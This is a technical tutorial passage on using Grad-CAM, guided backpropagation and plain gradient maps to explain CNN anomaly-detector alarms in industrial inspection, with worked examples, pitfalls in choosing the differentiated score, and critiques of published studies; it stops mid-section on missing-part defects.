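# Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as explanations of CNN anomaly detectors, and how to test them

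## What an anomaly alarm is, and what a map of it should show

An anomaly detector gives each input a single number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In industrial inspection, the input is a photograph of a product, and many detectors use a convolutional neural network (CNN), a program that learns from example images how to turn a grid of pixels into numbers. An alarm alone is not much help to an operator, because a score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.60 does not show where on the product to look.

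Engineers therefore often show a saliency map beside the alarm, which scores each pixel or region by its importance to the network's output. Two common methods are Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a layer inside the network, and guided backpropagation, which produces a map at the resolution of the image. Both use the gradient of the network's output and come from work on networks that sort photographs into object classes.

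### How a convolutional network turns an image into a number

A program stores a grey-scale photograph as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the photograph. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called the feature map. For example, a three-by-three kernel might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. The products add up to zero on evenly lit metal, but the sum is large where a dark patch meets a bright one to its right. This feature map therefore has high values at vertical edges that go from dark to bright, left to right.

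A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the convolution. It computes $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the grids, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Further layers repeat these steps, each applying many kernels to the previous layer's feature maps, so that later feature maps respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's output fits the training examples.

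Feature maps still roughly preserve position. Each value depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field, and the lower-left corner of a feature map corresponds to the lower-left corner of the photograph. The receptive field grows with depth, so location becomes less precise. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) built a detector whose last feature map doubles as its heat map. When they widened the receptive field from 53 pixels to 243, the chance that a defective pixel scored higher than a sound one in the heat map fell from 0.88 to 0.75.

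The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel alone changes a little. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the gradient there is about 2. Measuring gradients this way would take a separate run of the network for each pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer.

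### What the score measures

A supervised defect classifier learns from images labelled as sound or defective, and its score is the output for "defective". It needs defective examples, which a well-run production line rarely produces. Most anomaly detectors therefore learn from normal data (defect-free or ordinary examples) and score how badly a new image fits that data.

Anomaly detectors compute their scores in several ways. A one-class detector trains a network $\phi$ to map normal images close to a fixed point $c$, and its score is the distance from that point, for instance $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$. Some versions, including the one by Liznerski and colleagues, also train on unrelated or artificially damaged images as stand-ins for defects. A reconstruction model, typically an autoencoder, compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it as $r(x)$. Because it is trained only on normal images,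 it should rebuild a defect badly, so the score is the error $\|x-r(x)\|^2$.

A teacher-student detector starts with a network pretrained to classify everyday photographs. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's feature maps on normal data. It reproduces them poorly on unfamiliar content, so the difference between the two networks' feature maps is used as the anomaly score. The last family of detectors instead stores the pretrained network's features for normal images and scores a new image by the distance from its features to the nearest stored ones. PatchCore is a well-known example.

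Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, showed that density estimators, autoencoders and one-class networks all fit one scheme, which extracts features (or keeps the raw pixels), measures their distances from a template of normality, and pools those distances into one number. Teacher-student detectors and stored-feature detectors fit it too, with the teacher's features or the stored ones as the template.

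The threshold usually comes from normal images too, because defects are scarce and nobody can list every kind in advance. An engineer holds back some normal images, scores them, and sets the threshold at the highest score, a high percentile, or the mean plus a few standard deviations. So for every detector here except the supervised classifier, an alarm means that an image lies further from the normal data than nearly all of the held-back images, whether because of a defect or for some other reason.

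### The inspection images

The standard test bed for such detectors is MVTec AD, a dataset built to imitate factory inspection (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019). It has 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object and five kinds of texture, with 73 types of defect. Each category is a separate task. For the metal nut, a detector learns from 220 defect-free images and is tested on 115 others, of which 93 show a defect (*Mahalanobis PatchCore*, 2026).

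The defect masks make the dataset useful for judging heat maps. For each defective test image, annotators marked which pixels belong to the defect. They marked 1,888 regions, which cover about 2.7% of all test pixels. The masks partly reflect human convention, since annotators mostly counted doubtful pixels at the edge of a defect as defective and, where a part is missing, marked the place where it should have been. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, does not allow commercial use, so a manufacturer that wants the same kind of check in production has to draw masks for its own products.

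### The plain gradient map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, where $I$ is the image written as one long list of pixel values. The size of each weight in $w$ then gives the importance of its pixel. A CNN is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradients:

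$$S(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each pixel of a colour image has three gradients, one per channel. The map keeps the largest absolute value, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ indexes the channels. For an anomaly detector, the anomaly score replaces the class score $S$.

The backward pass follows one rule per type of layer. At a convolution, it convolves the incoming signal with a flipped copy of the kernel. At a max-pooling layer, it sends the signal only to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU, it lets the signal through where the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Guided backpropagation changes only the ReLU rule.

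Simonyan and colleagues read the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object. As a rough test, they turned the maps into bounding boxes for an object-localisation contest. With five guesses allowed per image, the boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, and it shows that gradients carry information about position. But they needed a colour-segmentation step to get from scattered pixels to a whole object, and the objects were everyday things in photographs, which are easier targets than a hairline scratch.

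Early results for anomaly scores were worse. Liznerski and colleagues computed gradient maps for a one-class detector and got mostly blobs in the middle of the image, which they judged useless as explanations. This is weak evidence, because they judged the maps by eye and were promoting a rival method. Early comparisons of saliency methods also prioritised how the maps looked, as Chaszczewicz (2023) describes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. Chaszczewicz also describes later randomisation tests, which found that some methods produced similar-looking maps for trained networks and networks with random weights.

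### Locating a defect and explaining an alarm

People use heat maps to answer two different questions, often without noticing. They want to know where the defect is, or which part of the image moved the score. Someone can answer the first question without a detector, by examining the nut and drawing a mask. The second question is about the detector, and a region moved its score if the score would drop once that region looked normal. A map is faithful to the degree that it marks the parts of the input on which the output depends, whether or not those parts are defective.

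An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A detector inspects grey-scale images of metal nuts, 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It compares each pixel $x_i$ with the same pixel $u_i$ in a typical normal image and adds up the squared differences, $s = \sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2$. The alarm threshold is 150. An ageing lamp has made every pixel 0.05 too dark when a nut arrives with a scratch covering 300 pixels, each of which differs from normal by 0.5.

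| Image | From the scratch | From the lighting | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched nut, ageing lamp | 75 | 163 | 238 | yes |
| Scratched nut, good lamp | 75 | 0 | 75 | no |
| Sound nut, ageing lamp | 0 | 164 | 164 | yes |

The lamp caused this alarm. The detector would still have raised it without the scratch, and with a good lamp the scratch alone would not have raised an alarm. The gradient at each pixel is $2(x_i - u_i)$, which has a size of 1.0 on the scratch and 0.1 everywhere else. The gradient map therefore shows a bright scratch on a dim background. It scores perfectly against the mask because it ranks every defective pixel above every sound one. An operator would conclude that the detector had caught the scratch and would not check the lamp.

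The detector in the example is crude, but it resembles an established method. Kauffmann and colleagues showed that nearly the same formula, squared distance from the average normal image, approximates kernel density estimation when images have very many pixels. Kernel density estimation is a classical way of scoring anomalies. More elaborate detectors also react to light. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tested detectors on images with altered brightness and camera distance. At the strongest alterations, two detectors gave most defect-free images a higher score than the median real anomaly had under ordinary conditions.

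MVTec AD would rarely expose this, because its photographs were taken with little variation in lighting, as *NFAD* (2026) notes. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, with at least four lighting conditions for each product. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested one recent detector, a transformer rather than a CNN, on both. The probability that a random defective image outscored a random defect-free one was 99.7% on the old set and 63.4% on the new one, where guessing gives 50%. Lighting explains only part of that gap, since the new set also has other difficulties, such as defects at the image border. A narrower comparison is between the two hidden test sets of MVTec AD 2, only one of which mixes the lighting conditions. The same detector's score for outlining defects was 34.5 on the unmixed set and 28.5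 on the mixed one, a fall of roughly a sixth. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a fall of 51.1% for another detector, MSFlow. Sensitivity to lighting evidently varies a lot between detectors, so an engineer has to measure it for the one in use.

A map can also miss the defect entirely even when the alarm is correct. Kauffmann and colleagues trained three detectors on MVTec AD and mapped their scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the score backwards through the network. They then compared the maps with the masks using cosine similarity (100 for a perfect match, 0 for no overlap). The middle columns below give results for a whole category, with the map figures calculated from the published differences. The last column describes a single image from that category.

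| Category and detector | Correct ranking of images (%) | Match of map and mask | Defect, and what the map marked instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, kernel density estimator | 94.7 | 32.1 | small perforations; the stripes of the grain |
| Bottle, autoencoder | 95.0 | 25.9 | contamination in the centre; fine detail near the rim |
| Zipper, one-class CNN | 92.4 | 17.5 | an opening in the zipper; the border between fabric and background |

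For comparison, a map with the same value everywhere would score about 16 against a mask that covers 2.7% of the image. Kauffmann and colleagues named the pattern after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's gestures, and blamed the structure of the detectors more than the data. For example, the autoencoder could rebuild the large contamination more easily than some harmless detail at the bottle's edge, so that detail dominated the error.

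This evidence depends on the relevance maps being faithful. When a map misses the mask, either the detector reacted to something other than the defect, or the detector worked properly and the map misrepresents it. Comparing the map with the mask does not show which of these happened.

Changing the input and measuring how the score changes avoids that problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, using a simple detector that scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the nearest normal images. Their maps attributed much of the score to the defects, but a good part to irrelevant background, mostly its finest detail. If the maps were right, removing fine detail should lower the scores. They switched to a better image-resizing method that smooths such detail away, and kept the detector and the products the same. The share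 of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore also lost accuracy under the same change.

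## Choosing which number to differentiate

A gradient map for an image classifier is made by differentiating one of its class outputs, such as "cat" or "bus". Most anomaly detectors have no class outputs. Their score comes from a formula applied after the network, often in separate code, and a program can differentiate the whole formula, part of it, or a different number nearby in the code. Each choice produces a plausible picture, but only differentiating the whole formula produces a map of the anomaly score.

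### The score for each kind of detector

In the table, $x$ is the image and $z = \phi(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes from it. The last column gives the signal that enters the network at the start of the backward pass.

| Detector | Number to differentiate | Signal entering the network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defect classifier | $\ell_d(x)$, the output for "defective" before any conversion to a probability (the logit) | 1 at that output |
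| One-class detector | $\lVert z - c\rVert^2$ | $2(z-c)$ |
| Gaussian fitted to normal features | $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance | $2\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ |
| Autoencoder | $\lVert x - r(x)\rVert^2$ | $-2(x-r(x))$ at the reconstruction, plus $2(x-r(x))$ directly at the image |
| Teacher-student detector | $\sum_l \lVert T_l(x) - S_l(x)\rVert^2$ over layers $l$ | $2(T_l-S_l)$ at the teacher, $-2(T_l-S_l)$ at the student |
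| Stored-feature detector | $\lVert z - m\rVert^2$, with $m$ the nearest stored feature | $2(z-m)$ |

For a classifier with one output, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell_d})$, and differentiating $p$ instead of the logit $\ell_d$ multiplies the whole map by $p(1-p)$. The pattern stays the same, but at $p = 0.999$ the map is about a thousand times weaker, so maps are faintest for the clearest defects. A classifier with separate outputs for "defective" and "sound" raises the alarm based on their difference, $\ell_d - \ell_s$, so that difference is the number to differentiate. A change that raises both outputs equally has no effect on the alarm.

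The best-known one-class network, Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), encloses the features of normal images in a sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as $\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - R^2$. The radius is the same for every image, so it does not affect the gradient. The training penalty, $\max\{0, \lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\}$, looks almost identical but is zero for every image inside the sphere, so a program that differentiates it by mistake returns a blank map for all of them. Deep SVDD can also collapse in training, when the network learns to map every image to nearly the same point. The score is then nearly constant, and its gradient is close to zero for any image.

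Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation by the normal spread in that direction, given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 on normal images and deviates from its mean by 0.3, while an independent feature has a standard deviation of 2 and deviates by 1. The gradients of the squared distance with respect to these features are 60 and 0.5. Features that hardly vary on normal images can therefore dominate the map, even when their deviation is small.

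For an autoencoder, the residual $x - r(x)$ is already an image, and many people show it as the heat map without differentiating anything. The gradient of the total error is a different map:

$$\nabla_x s = 2\,(I - J_r)^\top (x - r(x)),$$

where $J_r$ holds the derivatives of every reconstructed pixel with respect to every input pixel. A pixel with no error of its own can have a large gradient, because changing it would change the reconstruction elsewhere. Ma, Xie and Li (2024), in *Exploring Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection with Human Vision*, compared the two on aerial images that record many wavelengths per pixel. The gradient located anomalies more accurately than the residual did. Their full method does not differentiate the plain error, though. It first multiplies the error by a mask that favours small, spectrally unusual targets, and the mask alone also scored well, so the success of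 the full method is only partly due to the gradient.

The teacher in a teacher-student detector doesn't change during training, so programmers often run it with gradient tracking switched off. If the mapping code reuses that setting, the score is correct but the gradient is wrong. Suppose the input is a single number $x = 1$, the teacher is $T = 3x$ and the student is $S = 2x$. The score is $(3x-2x)^2 = x^2$, and its gradient at $x = 1$ is 2. With the teacher's output held constant at 3, the program returns $-2 \cdot 2 \cdot (3-2) = -4$, which has the wrong size and sign. Freezing the teacher's weights is harmless as long as the gradient still passes through the teacher to the image.

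Many detectors compute such a score for every patch of the image and then pool the results. If the alarm depends only on the highest patch score, the gradient starts from that one patch, and a second defect elsewhere may not appear on the map. Differentiating the sum of the patch scores would include the second defect, but that sum is not the score that crossed the threshold.

### The sign of the target

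A gradient map made of absolute values is the same for $s$ and $-s$, but a Grad-CAM map is not. Grad-CAM sums a layer's feature maps, using weights taken from the gradient, and then sets negative values to zero. Changing the target from $s$ to $-s$ reverses the sign of the sum, so the new map shows only the areas that were negative before and never overlaps with the old one.

Yang and colleagues differentiate $+s$ to mark regions that raise the anomaly score and $-s$ to mark regions that lower it. Their detector modifies Deep SVDD by training on a few labelled anomalies and keeping a margin between them and the normal images. In their demonstration, the handwritten digit 0 is the normal class. The normal examples are closed, regular loops, and the high-scoring anomalies often resemble a 1.

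That convention makes sense, but the demonstration is weak. It compares $-s$ maps of normal digits with $+s$ maps of abnormal ones, so the image and the sign change together, and it doesn't measure how well the maps match a known location. Showing both maps for the same image would be more informative. Another problem is that the gradient of the squared distance at the network's output shrinks near the centre, so the maps of what makes an image normal tend to be faintest for the most normal images.

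The sign more often goes wrong by accident. Some programs output a likelihood or a "normality" score, which falls as an image becomes stranger, and some classifiers use "defect-free" as their positive class. If Grad-CAM's sum with the correct sign is $3$ on a scratch and $-1$ on the metal around it, the map shows the scratch. The wrong sign changes these sums to $-3$ and $1$, so the map shows the metal instead. An engineer can rule this out by checking that the number being differentiated is higher for an obviously defective image than for a defect-free one.

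### Steps missing from the gradient path

Some detectors contain a step that automatic differentiation cannot pass through, such as a search for nearest neighbours in an external library. Kar, S and Bej (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection*, with a detector for X-rays, brain scans and three other kinds of medical image. A pretrained CNN produces 512 feature maps, each 7 by 7, and averages each map into one number. The detector then shifts this list of 512 numbers about a third of the way towards the weighted mean of its 50 nearest neighbours among the training and test images, and repeats this up to eight times. It then compresses the result to 256 numbers and computes the Mahalanobis distance from a Gaussian fitted to normal images that went through the same kind of shift.

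Kar and colleagues rebuilt this calculation in differentiable form for their Grad-CAM maps but left out the shift. They argue that this does no harm because the shift comes after the averaging, when the features no longer have positions, so it cannot alter the spatial structure of the feature maps. In their view, the shift only rescales the gradient uniformly, which would leave the heat map's pattern unchanged.

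The point about the feature maps is correct. But the heat map is a weighted sum of those 512 maps, and the weights come from the gradient. The pattern survives only if the shift multiplies all 512 weights by the same factor. If the neighbours stay fixed, each move keeps 0.67 of the image's own position, and after eight moves

$$z^* = a\,z + (1-a)\,m, \qquad a = 0.67^8 \approx 0.04,$$

where $m$ is an average of the neighbours' positions. Differentiating this step does multiply the whole gradient by the single factor $a$, as Kar and colleagues say. However, the Mahalanobis formula now applies at $z^*$ instead of $z$. Leaving aside the compression, the full gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}(z^*-\mu)$, and the shortened one along $\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. In general these agree only if $m$ lies on the straight line through $z$ and $\mu$, which local neighbours have no reason to do.

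The two maps can mark different regions, as an invented case with two features shows. The first feature responds to a lesion and the second to the ribs. The normal mean is $(0, 0)$, with equal spread in both directions. An image has features $(3, 1)$, and its neighbours average $(0, 2)$. Without the shift, the lesion feature gets three times the weight of the rib feature. With the shift, the image's features become roughly $(0.12, 1.96)$, and the rib feature gets about 16 times the weight of the lesion feature. The published map would therefore mark the lesion, while the score used to flag the image would depend mostly on the ribs.

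Real images may behave much better than this, but we can't tell from Kar and colleagues' paper, which reports no comparison of maps with and without the shift. The remaining evidence is one hand-picked abnormal image for each kind of scan. They write in the main text that the maps "sometimes highlight" relevant regions, but in the figure caption that the maps do so consistently. The detector ranks a random abnormal skin image above a random normal one only 70.5% of the time, yet the map in the skin example lies on the lesion, so a mediocre detector can evidently produce a convincing map.

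A partial repair takes little extra work because the existing code already computes $z^*$. A program can insert that value into the Mahalanobis formula and take the gradient there. This gradient omits the factor $a$, which is uniform, and any effect of the image on its neighbours, which may not be uniform.

Two checks catch most missing steps in any detector. The first is whether the differentiable version returns the same score as the version that raises the alarm, as it should. A version that omits the shift will usually fail this check, but one that has gradient tracking switched off for the teacher will pass. The second check therefore changes the input or the features slightly, reruns the complete detector, and compares the change in score with the change the gradient predicts. Several step sizes are worth trying because neighbour lists can change abruptly.

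### Several scores in one map

Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, combine three signals into one anomaly score. The deviation signal averages the highest-scoring tenth of the patches. The segmentation signal does the same for the pixels of a predicted defect mask. The uncertainty signal grows with the entropy of a classifier's probability $p$ that the image is anomalous. After bringing each signal to a range from 0 to 1, they multiply them together with exponents of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10:

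$$s = \hat{s}_{\text{dev}}^{\,0.55}\;\hat{s}_{\text{seg}}^{\,0.35}\;\hat{s}_{\text{ent}}^{\,0.10}.$$

The map does not follow this formula. Das and Bhuyan take absolute gradients of each signal separately, normalise each resulting map, average the three in equal parts and smooth the result. The gradient of the alarm score would be

$$\nabla s = \sum_c \frac{w_c\, s}{\hat{s}_c}\,\nabla \hat{s}_c,$$

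where $w_c$ is the exponent of signal $c$. The multipliers change from image to image. For a clear defect with signals of, say, 0.90 for deviation, 0.80 for segmentation and 0.05 for uncertainty, they come to 0.40, 0.28 and 1.29. The signal with the smallest exponent has the largest multiplier, because it is close to zero and small changes in it matter a lot to a product. Equal parts do not reproduce this, and neither would weighting the maps by the exponents.

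The uncertainty signal, entropy, is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls as the classifier becomes surer in either direction. Once $p$ is above 0.5, making the defect more obvious raises $p$ and lowers the entropy, which lowers the alarm score through this signal. In the true gradient, this contribution would partly cancel the others, but taking absolute values turns it into extra brightness. Normalising each map first also gives a signal with almost no gradient as much weight as one with a strong gradient.

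Uncertainty is also the weakest of the three at detection. On MVTec AD, with a tenth of the supposedly normal training images defective, uncertainty alone ranked a defective image above a normal one 62.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for deviation and 93.9% for segmentation. All three together reached 95.5%, so there is a case for including uncertainty in the score, but not for giving it a third of the weight in the map.

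The combined map finds defects, ranking a random defective pixel above a random sound one 92.9% of the time on MVTec AD. At the same level of contamination, Das and Bhuyan's earlier detector, for which they mapped the deviation score alone, reached 89.9%. But the newer detector also has a segmentation branch and trains on ten real defects per category, so the gain may come from the network rather than from averaging maps. Das and Bhuyan tested each signal's contribution to detection but not to the map. To explain an alarm, it is safer to differentiate the combined score itself or to show the three maps side by side with their values.

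### When a normal image lights up

For a squared distance, the gradient passed back into the network is $2(z-c)$. For a perfectly normal image, $z = c$, so this gradient is zero and the gradient map is blank, as it should be. For real normal images, $z$ differs slightly from $c$, so their maps contain small values. Plotting software commonly divides each map by its own maximum before colouring it, so the largest value appears fully red however small it was.

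Suppose a detector computes one feature for each of four regions of a part and raises an alarm when the squared distance exceeds 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we use the gradient with respect to these features as the map.

| | Sound part | Defective part |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations $z - c$ | 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.004 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 2 |
| Score | 0.000022 | 5.5 |
| Gradient $2(z-c)$ | 0.002, 0.004, 0.002, 0.008 | 1, 2, 1, 4 |
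| Divided by its own maximum | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 1 |
| Divided by 4 for both | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 1 |

If each map has its own scale, the two parts look identical, and an operator would see a hot spot on a part that is almost perfect. On the common scale, that part looks almost black.

An engineer can fix the common scale once from a set of reference images, as with the alarm threshold. The top of the colour range might be a high percentile of the map values on known defects, with higher values clipped. If no defects are available, the largest map values on held-back normal images can set the level below which the map stays dark. On a common scale, a faint defect just over the threshold may be hard to see. A second view, scaled to that image's map alone, helps if it appears only after an alarm and with the score printed beside it. Readers can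 seldom compare brightness across published maps. Liznerski and colleagues, for instance, adjusted the contrast separately for each method to bring out interesting features, so brightness in their figures is not comparable between methods.

A common scale does not help if the program differentiates the distance instead of its square. The gradient of $\lVert z-c\rVert$ is $(z-c)/\lVert z-c\rVert$, which always has length 1. In the example, its components are 0.21, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.85 for both parts, although one score is 250,000 times the other. The Mahalanobis distance of Kar and colleagues includes the square root, so its gradient also has length 1 once the features are measured in units of their normal spread. Differentiating the squared distance or multiplying the finished map by the distance restores the difference between the images.

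## Computing a Grad-CAM map of an alarm

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines the feature maps of one convolutional layer into a single coarse map, weighting each by how strongly the score responds to it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presented the method for image classifiers, but the method works with any differentiable output, including an anomaly score. It requires no retraining or changes to the network, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

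### From feature maps to heat map

The first step is to choose a convolutional layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of its channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid. The forward pass produces these values, and a backward pass from the score $s$ produces a gradient for each of them. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all positions, which gives one weight per channel:

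$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

A channel has a positive weight if raising its values would, on average, raise the anomaly score. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

This map has only as many cells as each feature map, often 14 by 14 or fewer. A program enlarges it to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from one cell to the next.

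Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid, with these feature maps and gradients:

$$A^1=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^1}=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^2}=\begin{bmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The average gradients, and therefore the weights, are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum and the final map are

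$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{bmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; M=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

so the map marks the top-left corner. If the program differentiates $-s$ instead, both weights change sign and the map becomes $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}$, which marks the opposite corner. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign on purpose in some of their maps, to find regions whose removal would make a classifier more confident of a class.

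The Grad-CAM paper justifies the final ReLU by arguing that negative values probably belong to other objects in the photograph. In tests on everyday photographs, bounding boxes drawn from the maps were wrong for 59.7% of images with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. The argument about other objects does not apply well to an anomaly score, which has no competing classes. Negative values here mark features that lower the score, and saving the weighted sum before the ReLU preserves both signs with no extra computation.

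Some evidence from classifiers suggests that the maps reflect what the network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in search-engine photographs, and its maps highlighted faces and hair. Most of the doctors in the training set were men, and nearly all the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, so the maps had revealed a real fault. In a broader test, they masked patches of 2,510 photographs and ranked the patches by how much masking each one changed the score. This ranking agreed only weakly with the maps, with a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

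A convincing map can also accompany a low score. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to a human viewer, until the network gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99% and both "dog" and "cat" practically zero. The maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that Grad-CAM can produce a neat map for a class with almost no probability, which is another reason to print the score beside the map.

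### Which layer to use

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because deeper layers respond to whole objects and their parts while still keeping rough positions. When they compared maps by eye, using a cat as the target, maps from shallower layers located the object less and less well. In a 200-layer network, maps from neighbouring layers mostly looked alike, with larger changes where the grid changes size, so comparing one layer from each grid size is usually enough.

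It is less clear whether the last layer is also best for defects. Recognising a cat takes whole-object features, whereas a scratch is a local irregularity that earlier layers may represent well. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) found a small advantage for an earlier layer when they fitted anomaly detectors to features from a pretrained network. Detectors using features from the network's seventh stage ranked a defective image above a sound one 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for those using the final pooled features. This result concerns detection rather than maps, but it is a good reason to try more than one layer.

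The choice of layer also depends on how the detector computes its score. A layer that comes after the features used in the score has no effect on the score, so the gradient there is zero or missing. A teacher-student detector often adds up the differences between teacher and student features at several layers. The gradient at the deepest of these layers contains only that layer's term, so a Grad-CAM map computed there leaves out the differences at earlier layers.

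Deeper layers give coarser Grad-CAM maps. ResNet-18, a common small network, reduces an image of 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 8 by 8, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Suppose a scratch 20 pixels long and 3 pixels wide activates a single cell. Bilinear enlargement turns that cell into a soft blob, and the part of the blob above half its peak value covers about 630 pixels, compared with 60 for the scratch. The blob is centred on the cell, wherever in the cell the scratch lies. Interpolation alone produces the blob's smooth outline, which can be mistaken for the shape of the defect.

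The coarse grid of a Grad-CAM map affects thin structures most. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for training a network to outline objects, and the network failed to mark some very thin bicycles. They suspected that the maps' 14-by-14 grid was the cause. If the detector accepts a larger input image, the grid will be finer, but the features and possibly the score will also change, so the engineer has to refit the detector to the normal data and reset the threshold.

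### Results on one-class detectors

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, made Grad-CAM maps for a detector that learns in two stages. A network first learns features from normal images without labels, for example by learning to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. Kernel density estimation then scores a new image's features $f$ by their closeness to the features $y$ of the normal images:

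$$\mathrm{KDE}(f)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_y \exp\!\big(-\gamma\lVert f-y\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence of a normal image fades with distance. The gradient with respect to $f$ is $-2(f-m)$, where $m$ is an average of the normal features that gives the nearest ones the most weight. Apart from the sign, this is the gradient of a squared distance from a centre that adapts to each image.

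One experiment used either cats or dogs as the normal class and the other animal as the anomaly. Another used faces without glasses as normal images and faces with glasses as anomalies. The maps mostly highlighted regions a person would choose, such as the dog's face or the glasses. For comparison, Sohn and colleagues also mapped an older detector that scores images with a classifier trained to recognise rotations. The older detector separated cats from dogs nearly as well, with an AUROC of 86.1% against 89.6%, but its maps sometimes highlighted a person in the background.

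If those maps are right, the detector has a weakness that the detection figures don't show. However, Sohn and colleagues showed only example pictures and did not measure how well the maps matched the glasses or the animals. They also did not state the sign, which matters because the KDE score is higher for more normal images. Such pictures can also look sensible for reasons unrelated to training, which randomisation tests check for.

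In *CutPaste*, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish normal images from copies in which a small patch had been cut out and pasted elsewhere in the same image. Some patches were rectangles covering 2% to 15% of the image, and others were thin strips resembling scars. They then fitted a Gaussian to the network's features for normal images and used it to score new ones. The detector reached an image-level AUROC of 95.2% on MVTec AD, although it never saw a real defect in training.

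Grad-CAM maps of this detector reached a pixel AUROC of 88.3%, meaning that a random defective pixel scored higher than a random defect-free one 88.3% of the time. Li and colleagues called the maps "visually pleasing" but then trained a second detector on small patches. It scores overlapping patches spaced four pixels apart, and the resulting 57-by-57 grid of anomaly scores forms the map without any gradients. These maps reached a pixel AUROC of 96.0%.

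Part of this gap probably comes from resolution, since the last layer of ResNet-18 would give only an 8-by-8 grid for the same images. The patch map locates defects better, but it cannot explain an alarm raised by the whole-image detector, because it comes from a different detector. An engineer who wants both good localization and an explanation of the alarm could use the patch detector to raise the alarm too, for instance whenever its highest patch score passes a threshold. The map would then consist of the same scores that led to the alarm.

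### When a part is missing

Grad-CAM multiplies weights by activations, so it can only mark places where some channel is active. Where a component is missing, there may be no active channel. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and uses a common type of score.

Many detectors average each feature map into one number before measuring a distance:

$$z_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij},\qquad s=\sum_k (z_k-c_k)^2,$$

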